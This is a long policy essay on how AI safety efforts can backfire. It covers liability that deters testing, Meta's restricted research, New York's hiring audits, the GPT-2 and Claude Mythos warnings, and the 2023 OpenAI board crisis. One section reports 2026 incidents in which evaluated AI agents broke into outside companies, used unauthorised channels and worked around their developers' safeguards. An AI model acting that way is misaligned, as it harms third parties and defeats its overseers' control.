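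Campaigning for weak laws also takes time, which Dickens thinks would usually do more good if spent on strong ones. He still concluded that weak laws are good, though strong laws are much better. He pointed out that supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act took nothing away from a stronger bill, because neither was competing with one. An organisation could endorse them in a short statement and go back to its main work.

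Others see more value in weak measures. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues for rewarding companies that act safely, partly because the American government has been hostile to stricter rules. It argues that incentives can improve companies' safety culture and lay the groundwork for stronger regulation. These benefits should not be counted in full, because crowding-out experiments suggest that a badly designed reward can weaken the motives it is supposed to support.

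Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, were more worried about the problems that temporary fixes cause in the long term. Programmers call it technical debt when a shortcut taken to finish on time makes every later feature harder to build. Ramzanali and Lenhart saw a similar debt in technology policy, where governments stretch laws written for other purposes instead of passing suitable ones. One of their examples is the June 2026 export restriction on Anthropic's models, which the government lifted within weeks after informal negotiations.

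Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now, but consider them incomplete because they leave out the markets for data, cloud computing and online services on which AI depends. They want Congress to create an expert agency with broader powers. The gaps in the first law are a good reason to pass a second, but they are not evidence that the first makes a second less likely. A legislature that waited for a complete solution would have no protection in place in the meantime.

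The best recent evidence comes from California, and it is mixed. SB 53 was a first step in that the main House draft borrowed heavily from it and added independent audits. But the same draft would have stopped states from going further, and having SB 53 as a model may have made that bargain easier to propose. Trahan's planned revision would remove this drawback by leaving states free to pass stricter laws.

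## Rules that reward not looking or complying only on paper

Many AI safety rules work only if companies find out what their products do and record it. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, and the 2026 House draft would require audits. A company that expects its findings to hurt it may test less or keep fewer records. It may also decide that a rule does not cover its product, or publish a document that satisfies the rule without making anyone safer.

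### When testing does not pay

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its chatbot has a fault that could seriously injure people. A test that would reveal the fault costs $1 million, and repairing the fault costs $5 million. If the fault exists and isn't repaired, the company expects to pay victims $20 million for future injuries.

Without a test, the expected cost is 20 percent of $20 million, or $4 million. With a test, the company pays $1 million for certain and has a 20 percent chance of also paying for the repair, so testing lowers the expected cost to $2 million.

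But the chatbot is already on sale, and a written test result would help people the chatbot has already injured win lawsuits they would otherwise lose. If losing those lawsuits would cost the company $15 million, the expected cost of testing rises to $5 million ($1 million plus 20 percent of $20 million). The company now saves $1 million by not testing, and its customers keep using a product that may be dangerous.

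More generally, let q be the chance of a fault, T the cost of the test and R the cost of the repair. U is the liability the company expects if the fault stays in place undiscovered, and K is the extra liability that a finding creates. Testing pays only if T + q(R + K) is less than qU, which means:

K < U − R − T/q

In the example, the limit is $10 million. Liability for harm (U) encourages testing, and only the extra liability for knowledge (K) discourages it. A court raises U when it treats a failure to test as negligence. If U rose above $25 million, the company would go back to testing, even with K at $15 million.

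### Prodigy and Section 230

An American court created a similar incentive in 1995. Prodigy, an online service with about two million subscribers, ran bulletin boards and advertised itself as suitable for families. Its software screened messages for offensive language, and volunteers and contractors known as board leaders could delete posts that broke its guidelines. The brokerage Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for libel after a user of Prodigy's financial board called one of the brokerage's share offerings a "major criminal fraud".

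In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court ruled that Prodigy was legally a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had chosen to control what its users posted. A few years earlier, another court had refused to hold a rival service, CompuServe, responsible for a newsletter it carried, because CompuServe had no more control over its contents than a library or newsstand would. Prodigy's users posted 60,000 messages a day, far too many for its staff to read. After the ruling, a service that deleted insults but missed a libel was in more legal danger than one that deleted nothing.

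Ain rejected the objection that online services would stop moderating. He reasoned that if customers wanted a family-friendly service, the market would pay Prodigy enough to cover the extra risk. That may have been true of Prodigy, which had built its business on such customers. His argument is less convincing for a service that gained little from moderating.

The ruling had little time to change anyone's behaviour. That October, Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop its $200 million suit and not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the decision overturned, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which, as the Digital Media Law Project explains, gives online services immunity for most of what other people post. The case is a clear example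 of a legal penalty for looking, but we can't tell from it how many services would have stopped looking if the penalty had lasted.

Section 230 also shows how a remedy can go too far. It removed the extra liability for moderating (K), but it also removed most of the liability for harmful posts (U). Services could then moderate or ignore harmful posts with little legal risk, so their reasons to moderate came mainly from users, advertisers and their own standards.

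### Meta's research on harm to children

Section 230 largely shields social media companies from liability for what their users post, so people who believe that social media harmed them have begun to sue over how the companies designed their products and what the companies knew about the dangers. In these lawsuits, a company's own research into those dangers can be the best evidence against it.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal research on how the company's products affected teenagers' mental health. After The Wall Street Journal reported on the research, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg suggested in an email to two senior colleagues that the company might do less of it, and observed that Apple did not seem to study such things. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* describes the email, in which he considered a change but did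 not order one. In his public statement, *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, he promised more research and said he was worried about "the incentives that are being set here" when critics attacked organisations for studying their own effects.

Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta (formerly Facebook) from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that the company restricted research immediately after Haugen's disclosures (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He said that lawyers had to approve plans, data and reports at every stage of sensitive projects, and that outside contractors stored reports of harm so that Meta could claim not to know about them.

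In one of Sattizahn's first studies of Meta's virtual reality headsets, 44 percent of users reported harm, from rudeness to sexual advances, in the previous three weeks. He said Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also said Meta told him to erase evidence that children in Germany had faced demands for sex acts and nude photos while using the headsets.

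Cayce Savage, who led Meta's research on young users of virtual reality, similarly claimed that Meta told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. Website Planet reports that a Meta lawyer told another researcher to avoid collecting evidence that children used the headsets at all, "due to regulatory concerns". A possible motive is that American privacy law gives a general-audience service special duties towards children under 13 only once it actually knows that they are using it.

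Meta denies all this. Its spokeswoman, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), said the allegations relied on "a few examples stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She said Meta had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies on social issues since early 2022. She also denied that the company had a blanket ban on research about children under 13. Savage (2025) called that denial untruthful in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. The number of approved studies doesn't settle the dispute, because the whistleblowers complained largely about what lawyers removed from studies before or after approving them.

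In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read four documents from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. The lawyers had told the researchers to "remove" or "block" parts of their research on teenagers, to limit Meta's liability.

In October 2025 Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used this advice to engage in a crime, fraud or similar misconduct, so Meta could not keep the documents confidential. She expressly did not decide whether Meta had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said it had not deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

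Other courts have not all agreed with Williams. A federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about certain documents on Meta's research (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's ruling stand because it saw no clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta's appeal. A month later another federal judge refused to let Meta broadly block testimony from a former researcher who said its lawyers had interfered with his work, but she also questioned whether the testimony was relevant (Daily Journal, 2026, *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight*).

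Juries have punished Meta for concealing dangers as well as for creating them. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty after finding that the company had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation and harm to children's mental health, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had deliberately built addictive products and awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

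Meta probably restricted some research because of the legal danger, and did so more after 2021, but its reluctance was not entirely a reaction to Haugen. In a 2020 project, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. In court filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta is accused of ending the project because of these findings.

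Haugen's leak backfired only if the research that Meta stopped would have protected more children than public pressure and the lawsuits did. That seems unlikely if, as Sattizahn said, managers were already rejecting simple safety changes that might reduce time spent on the site, since research that nobody acts on protects very few people. The effect of Meta's losses on other companies is harder to judge. A CNBC report reproduced by Currier noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in studying the effects of their models. Both companies can now see how much such research may cost them in court.

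### When AI agents broke into other companies

The AI incidents of 2026 were an early test of whether developers would disclose embarrassing findings. Between 11 and 13 July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels and worked around OpenAI's safeguards, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated*.

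Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, and later acknowledged this publicly. In August, OpenAI published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports the same day.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Google confirmed a similar case after a press report.

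The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the industry by then. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, although an official did not confirm it until 30 September. In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI that did concern the Hugging Face breach.

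OpenAI's disclosure therefore cannot have caused the FTC investigation. Hawley's inquiry came after the disclosure, but Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. OpenAI might have faced harsher questions if it had stayed silent and someone else had traced the attack to it.

The disclosures also continued despite the investigations. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, and later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. Both companies paused some of their training or testing.

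It is hard to tell whether companies became more open, because they may have disclosed more incidents only because more occurred, and nobody can count the ones they kept quiet. SB 53 may have required them to report some of the disclosed incidents to California anyway. The victim of a break-in may also notice it, whereas few people outside Meta could have noticed that a question was missing from a survey. The 2026 incidents are evidence against the claim that investigations always silence developers, but they reveal little about what developers do with test results that nobody else can see.

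### New York's missing hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to score or rank job applicants to have the tools audited for bias every year. An independent auditor must check whether a tool favours applicants of one sex or some racial groups, and the employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the requirements on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software.

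For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers that autumn as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 had published both.

The rest had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can use the same software, and the law may cover only one of them, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not.

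Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". When outsiders find no audit, they cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool is not covered. This makes it impossible to calculate what share of employers comply.

The published audits reported few large differences between groups. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from each group. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 can attract attention from federal regulators, though it does not prove discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8.

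But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios from its website before the study began. The law does not ban biased tools, and fines for a single continuing violation total at most $547,500 a year. An unfavourable audit could help rejected applicants or a federal agency win a much larger case, so a cautious lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to risk the fine.

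The city did little to change this calculation. In December 2025, Thomas DiNapoli, New York State's comptroller, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" after an audit (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to the comptroller's summary, the city had most trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, which the law was supposed to prevent (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The city agreed to adopt most of his recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

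### Ineffective or falsely reassuring?

An ineffective law wastes money, and if it also gives false assurance, it can leave people less safe than they were before, because they trust something they shouldn't and take fewer precautions.

Selective publication could make the tools look better than they are. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and half of the tools have ratios below 0.8. If 48 of the employers with low ratios hide their audits, the public sees 50 good results and two bad ones. The pass rate among published audits would be 96 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent.

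That mistake does harm only if somebody acts on it, and few applicants could have, because the trained students often failed to find the documents even after clicking through more than 15 pages on average. None of the reports they found had enough information to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who sees no notice might wrongly assume that no software is involved, but many applicants would have assumed that without the law.

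The available evidence therefore fits an ineffective law better than a backfire. The risk of false assurance is greater for legislators elsewhere, who might conclude from the published audits that hiring software is mostly fair. Local Law 144 may also have had effects that nobody has measured. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City but still used them for other jobs. Whether this helped applicants depends on how biased its human recruiters are, and no law requires the employer to publish that.

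### Making it pay to look

One remedy is a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish a company that meets certain conditions. In the chatbot example, a legislature could specify that a test result adds no liability if the company promptly repairs the fault. Testing and repairing would cost an expected $2 million, compared with $4 million for not testing. A company that tested and left the fault in place would face an expected cost of $8 million ($1 million plus 20 percent of $35 million). The safe harbour therefore keeps the penalty for ignoring a known danger, which a broad immunity like Section 230 removes.

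A safe harbour may deprive people injured before the repair of the evidence they need to win compensation. A legislature could protect companies only from fines and punitive damages, which made up half of the Los Angeles award, but the remaining liability might still discourage testing. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had offered a safe harbour to employers who published audits, so we cannot tell from Local Law 144 how many more would have published with one.

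Mandatory incident reporting instead makes harm harder to hide, which gives companies more reason to fix faults. It is most useful for events that outsiders can also detect, such as the Hugging Face attack, because a company that stays silent risks being found out. For faults that only the company could discover, a duty to report may give it another reason not to look. A duty to test would avoid this problem. In the chatbot example, an expected fine of just over $1 million for not testing would be enough to make testing worthwhile.

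With independent audits, a company no longer decides whether to look for problems, but only if someone else decides which products need an audit. Auditors also need access to the system. New York City's Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, although the vendors that sell the software usually hold the data and the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also don't specify how auditors should get access, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

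Who pays the auditor matters too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported that factories met the legal limit when they did not. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements checked. These auditors reported more accurately, and the factories reduced their pollution. The House draft of 2026 would have AI developers hire their own auditors, much as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment.

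## Loss of trust in warnings and in overseers

Audits and incident reports protect people only if someone believes them and has the authority to act. Efforts to promote beneficial AI can reduce both trust and authority. If a company warns of a danger that never appears, the public may ignore its next warning. If a board tries to restrain a developer and fails, the developer's staff may stop accepting the board's decisions. The harm that offsets the benefits of these efforts comes years later, when a warning or an intervention matters more.

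### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a company builds 100 AI models, 20 of them dangerous. It warns the public about 18 of the dangerous models and, by mistake, about 8 of the harmless ones. The chance that a model with a warning is dangerous is then 18 in 26, or 69 percent. If the company instead warned about 40 of the harmless models, the chance would be only 18 in 58, or 31 percent, and it would be reasonable for people to pay less attention to its warnings.

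An outside test can repair much of this damage. Suppose the test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the company's. When the test confirms a warning, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 95 percent if the warning came from the careful company and 80 percent if it came from the careless one. The gap between the two companies shrinks from 38 percentage points to 15.

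Whether a false alarm backfires depends mostly on what comes later. If a later danger is likely and serious enough, even a small loss of trust in warnings can outweigh any good the false alarm did.

### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity-seeking

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a short prompt with a page of plausible text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways to misuse it, such as producing misleading news, impersonating people and automating spam. The company withheld the full model and published one about 8 percent of its size. It called this decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was right. It expected that some researchers could build a copy, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

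The evidence for the danger was thin. OpenAI itself said that it took a few tries to get a good sample and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for AI, was among those who called the announcement an irresponsible publicity stunt. The Next Web quoted another researcher who complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researchers he knew of had. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI also had defenders, and The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that researchers have to consider misuse before they release anything.

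In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release" of GPT-2, publishing a larger version every few months and watching what people did with it. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling built a full-size copy and published it. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training the copy at about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that so many people could do the same that withholding the model protected nobody, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

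The warning did persuade some people. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, describes a student in Munich who had planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence also held back some of their models. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, said he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted" (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, MIT Technology Review, 2019).

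OpenAI released the full model in November, nine months after the announcement, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched public forums where people organise disinformation and abuse, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little about the technology. This talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media coverage of the announcement had prompted it. If they were right, the warning had drawn attention to the misuse it was meant to prevent, but they found no sign that anyone had acted on the talk.

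The finding is limited because OpenAI could not watch governments or skilled criminals, and the model's text could deceive people. In one group of readers, 72 percent judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Terrorism researchers also showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

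Withholding GPT-2 probably explains little of the lack of misuse, because a full-size copy was public by the end of August. More likely, the model was not yet useful enough to spammers and propagandists, since producing convincing messages in bulk still took a lot of human supervision. OpenAI had warned of a real kind of danger several years too early, and many people remembered only that it had called a model too dangerous to release and then released it.

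### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who had both worked on the GPT-2 announcement, later helped to found Anthropic, which issued the next warning of this kind. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It declined to release the model to the public.

Anthropic gave eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasted Anthropic's evidence with OpenAI's in 2019. Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and described some of them in detail. One was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

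Outsiders could also check the model's hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test could not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

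In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities in May were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

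So the warning was at least partly right, and some institutions acted on it quickly. German banks consulted the authorities, and the Bank of England said testing of AI risks had intensified, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Security experts were divided. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, said a large fraction of his colleagues considered the model "pretty much what was expected". Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it a big deal but not the end of the world, and pointed out that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity.

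### Did GPT-2 make people doubt the warning about Mythos?

Two months after the warning, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explicitly connected the Mythos announcement to the one for GPT-2 and named several people who had worked on both. He accused them of having used the same strategy for seven years: "Scare, hype, release."

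Marcus has long been sceptical of AI companies and might well have dismissed the warning anyway. The experts in Scientific American based their doubts on what earlier models could already do and on how easy the tests were, and neither cited GPT-2. The programmer Simon Willison acknowledged the old suspicion, telling readers that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was probably justified this time. A week after the announcement, Willison (2026) wrote that the AI Security Institute's analysis supported Anthropic's claims.

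This is roughly what the arithmetic of false alarms predicts. People had reason to discount a company's word after GPT-2, but the outside test gave them independent evidence to believe it. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who remembered GPT-2 took Mythos less seriously than others did, so a modest loss of belief could have gone unnoticed. There is no sign of a loss large enough to stop banks, regulators or software companies from responding.

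The April warning may have been true even though Anthropic released a similar model in June. Anthropic had said from the start that it intended to release such models once it had tried out safeguards on a less dangerous one, and in the meantime its partners could repair some of the flaws. But the public can't easily tell whether a company releases a model because the danger has passed or because it wants the revenue. Two months before the warning, Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which made its motives harder to trust. A company can give people a way to check by saying in advance which test results would justify a release.

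### How people respond to warnings of extinction

Warnings that AI could kill everyone might also draw attention away from present risks, such as biased software or faked images. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. If the warnings do distract from these risks, they could leave AI less beneficial even when the people who issue them are sincere.

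*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news items about catastrophic risks from AI, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or nothing, as assigned, and then rated various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

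The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point in both experiments that used a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the third and largest experiment, every group considered present harms more likely than catastrophes.

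One result supports the critics, but it was probably a fluke. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, 4,800 people answered the same question, and there was a small difference in the opposite direction, easily explained by chance.

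Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, so they can't show how politicians, journalists and funders set their priorities. The critics were at least as worried about these groups, which have limited time and money and might neglect present harms even if the public does not.

Extinction warnings may also fail to move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst of the six themes.

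Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, and they want to mobilise the public, so they had good reason to find out what works. But their method only ranks messages against each other, so an extinction warning could come last and still be better than saying nothing. They also asked people what they would do, and did not observe what those people did.

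People who choose to hear a warning about AI can change their minds considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among newcomers to the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered theirs and none raised them. The survey had no comparison group, and the attendees' starting estimate of 50 percent indicates that they were far from typical.

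None of these studies followed people after a warning had apparently failed to come true, which is the case that matters most for trust. The pessimism about AI in the November 2026 exit poll is weak evidence against widespread fatigue, because cyberattacks and data centres may have contributed more to it than any warning did.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known case of developers rejecting their overseers also comes from OpenAI. In 2023 a non-profit board controlled the company and had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November four of the board's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

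The board said it removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. It offered no examples and did not give safety as a reason. Emmett Shear, who served as interim chief executive for a few days, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees were loyal to Altman or angry that nobody would explain the decision. They also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion.

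Altman was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him.

Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. On her account, safety mattered indirectly, because directors who can't rely on the chief executive's answers can't know whether the safety work is adequate.

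OpenAI's new board relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had fired Sam Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The review found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

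Further details came out in Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

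### How much authority the board had to lose

The dismissal worked against the directors' own aim, which was to have a chief executive they could oversee. Five days later he was back in charge, and three of the four directors had lost their seats. If they had done nothing, OpenAI would have kept a board with several members willing to challenge him.

Some of the people most concerned with safety then left OpenAI. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team they had led, which was set up to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. John Schulman, another founder who worked on making models safe, moved to Anthropic in August. In October Miles Brundage, one of the main authors of the GPT-2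 report, left, and OpenAI disbanded his team, which had advised on how ready the company and the world were for more capable AI.

These departures cannot all be attributed to the failed dismissal. Sutskever could hardly have stayed long after it, but Leike described a long-running disagreement about priorities, Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on research, and Brundage wanted to publish more freely. A fast-growing company that earned its money from products might have lost these three anyway.

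The staff letter also revealed a weakness that existed before November 2023. The board had the formal power to dismiss anyone, but OpenAI depended on employees who could leave together, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. A dismissal over a clear danger might have gone differently, because some employees would have sided with the directors. But any board that acted without persuading the staff risked a mass walkout, and this one had not tried to persuade them.

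The failed dismissal may have worked like the fine in Haifa, which showed parents how little they had to fear. Before the dismissal, the chief executive had to consider that the board might remove him. Afterwards, he and everyone else knew what would probably happen if it tried. If so, the board did lose influence, but that influence had depended more on its power being untested than on actual control of the company.

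Formal oversight of OpenAI later became stronger. In September 2024 the company gave a board safety committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the power to delay model releases. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware preserved that committee. State officials can enforce those agreements, which is backing the 2023 board never had. The crisis may have helped bring about these changes, because it led regulators and the public to ask who controlled OpenAI.

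The dismissal therefore seems to have backfired on the directors who attempted it, though it is less clear that it backfired on oversight of OpenAI as a whole. OpenAI's employees do not always side with management, as their outcry over Brockman's political donations showed. A safety committee that wants to stop a release will need many of the same employees to accept its decision, and they are more likely to do so if it explains why.

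## Warnings and safety research that speed up AI development

A warning can do harm even when people believe it. Warnings that AI is dangerous usually also imply that it is powerful, and some listeners will decide to build it themselves, or to build it before a rival does. Safety research carries a related risk, because a model that reliably does what people want is also easier to sell. The offsetting loss, O, is then mostly a loss of time to prepare, because powerful systems arrive sooner.

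### Laboratories founded out of fear

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Yudkowsky is best known for warning that such AI would probably kill everyone. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the London laboratory DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023).

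Part of this is well supported. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky, who at first wanted to speed AI up, influenced Thiel's early investments in AI and helped connect him with DeepMind. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. The claim "more than anyone else" is only Altman's opinion, and Altman had reason to needle Yudkowsky, a critic who has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

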